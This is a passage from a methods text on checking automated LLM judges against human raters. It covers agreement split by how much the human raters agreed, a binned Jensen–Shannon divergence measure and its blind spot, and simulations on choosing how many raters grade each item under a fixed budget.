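The first approach takes the least work and should usually come first, although Beesetty's study showed that kappa can change considerably depending on how researchers count an option like "Unclear". Response sets take raters more effort. In the simulation, the fourth approach worked nearly as well as response sets until about 20% to 30% of the people who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one.

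### Splitting results by human uncertainty

A single agreement figure for all items can make a judge look as good as people when it isn't. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, showed this by grouping items according to how much the human raters agreed. Two of their datasets were SNLI and MNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs, both with five human labels per item. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, which labeled each item 20 times. The "judge" columns compare its most common label with the human majority:

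| Krippendorff's alpha | MNLI: people | MNLI: judge | SNLI: people | SNLI: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| All five people agree | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Four of five agree | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Three or fewer agree | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

On MNLI as a whole, the judge seems slightly better than people. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion caused by the disputed items, because the judge does much worse than people on items where all five annotators agree.

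The human figures in the last three rows are a poor standard, though, because the same five labels determined the groups. A sixth person would probably fall short of 1.00 too. We can use the published percentages for a fairer test by setting aside each person in turn and looking only at the items on which the other four agree. On MNLI, the fifth person agrees with the other four 92% of the time, and the judge does 88% of the time. On SNLI, the figures are 91% and 80%. The judge is still worse than a person where the answer is clear, but on MNLI the gap is much smaller than the difference between 1.00 and 0.83 suggests.

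Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a judge that labels at random. With pass/fail grades, it agrees with each of two people 50% of the time, so it appears to beat them if they agree with each other on fewer than half the items.

For SummEval, they compared judges with the median of three experts' scores. On coherence, ordinal alpha for Mistral Large was 0.49, not far below the experts' 0.55. But on the 12% of summaries where all three experts gave the same score, it was only 0.35. The rank correlation on those summaries was higher, at 0.62, so the model could tell better summaries from worse ones but used the scale differently. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts' median score was 5 for more than 24% of summaries.

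The experts' scores were more consistent when the median was 1 or 5 than when it was between 2 and 4. Part of the difference arises because scores can stray in only one direction from the end of a scale. Still, the result suggests that experts agree more about the worst summaries than about mediocre ones. A judge that never gives a 1 can't single out the worst summaries, which matters when the goal is to find failures.

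For tasks where people's perceptions legitimately differ, Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure called binned Jensen–Shannon divergence:

1. Group the items by the median human score, or by the most common human label if the labels have no order.
2. In each group, pool all the human grades into one distribution and all the judge's grades into another.
3. Average the two distributions, and measure how far each one is from this average with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The mean of the two results is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.
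4. Average the results over the groups, weighted by the number of items in each.

The measure needs no single correct grade and works with as few as three raters per item, because it pools grades across items. Pooling also hides mistakes on individual items. In Dataset B, the majority failed 20 outputs, which received 52 fails and 8 passes. Suppose a judge grades each of these outputs three times, always fails the 8 that one person passed, and gives 8 passes to outputs that all three people failed. Its totals are also 52 fails and 8 passes, so its divergence for this group is 0 even though its passes went to the wrong outputs. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend also reporting results split by human uncertainty.

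### How many raters does each item need?

With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000 people could each try one meal or 20 people could try the same 50 meals. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

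The evidence comes from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026). For each item, the simulator draws the share of people who would give each grade, using patterns from real datasets. It then generates grades for people and for two models. Model A follows the same shares as people, while Model B follows shares with some noise added. A good evaluation should detect that Model A is closer to people. Since both models grade the same items as people, the setup resembles a comparison of two automatic judges.

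Pandita and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 human grades, with 1 to 500 raters per item. The next table gives the smallest budget that could detect the difference (*p* ≤ 0.05) when noise made up 30% of Model B's shares. Majority-vote accuracy compares each model's most common grade with the most common human grade. Total variation adds up the differences between the model and human shares for each grade.

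| Dataset | Accuracy: human grades | Accuracy: raters × items | Total variation: human grades | Total variation: raters × items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (online comments) | 2,500 | 1 × 2,500 | 1,000 | 120 × 8 |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 | 1 × 1,000 | 500 | 80 × 6 |
| D3code (offensive texts) | 2,500 | 2 × 1,250 | 1,000 | 140 × 7 |
| Jobs, question 1 (tweets, 5 possible answers) | 250 | 1 × 250 | 250 | 40 × 6 |
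| Jobs, question 3 (tweets, 12 possible answers) | 500 | 100 × 5 | 250 | 240 × 1 |

Accuracy and total variation call for nearly opposite designs, with few raters per item for accuracy and more for total variation. When each item has many grades, a majority vote removes most of the noise from Model B's grades, which closes the gap in accuracy with Model A. Using the same number of grades on fewer items also makes the result less stable. In simulations with 2,500 grades based on the Toxicity data, Model A scored higher on accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, 65% with ten and 41% with a hundred. Total variation improves with more raters because a few grades give only a crude estimate of how people divide. With three raters, for example, the failure share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

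*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible than collecting fewer.

The item counts in the last column may be too low in practice. The simulator adds noise to Model B on every item, so six or eight items can be enough to detect the noise. Real judges tend to fail on particular kinds of output, such as long answers or rare languages, and eight items would miss most of these. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommended designs on newly collected grades. The simulations support using more than ten raters to measure the spread of opinion, but not building a benchmark from a handful of outputs.

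A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that even the large budgets are too small. The first simulator treats every grade as if it came from a different person, but the same people usually grade many items, and a strict rater affects all of them. The follow-up therefore resampled real raters along with their grades. For the Toxicity data, where the same people graded batches of 20 comments, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 grades. For DICES, where all 123 raters graded all 350 conversations, the budget for a measure similar to total variation stayed at 1,000, but the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

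The follow-up also weakens the advice to use one rater per item for accuracy. One rater was still best for the Toxicity data, but 40 were best for DICES, however the raters were resampled. Researchers should run a simulation on pilot grades from their own task before choosing a design.

With a fixed number of grades, using more raters per output means grading fewer outputs, which is especially a problem when failures are rare. Suppose 5% of outputs are failures and 1,000 grades are available. With one rater per output, the sample contains about 50 failures. With ten raters per output, it contains about five. With a hundred, the sample is only ten outputs, and there is a 60% chance that none of them is a failure.

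A two-stage design avoids much of this extra grading. For example, if one rater grades 500 outputs and fails 25, ten new raters could grade those 25 and a random 25 of the 475 passes, without knowing which is which, for another 500 grades. The new raters' grades show how people divide on both groups. Estimates for all 500 outputs must count each sampled pass 19 times, since the 25 sampled passes represent all 475. As with any failure subset, the agreement figure should exclude the first rater's grades, which were used to select the outputs.
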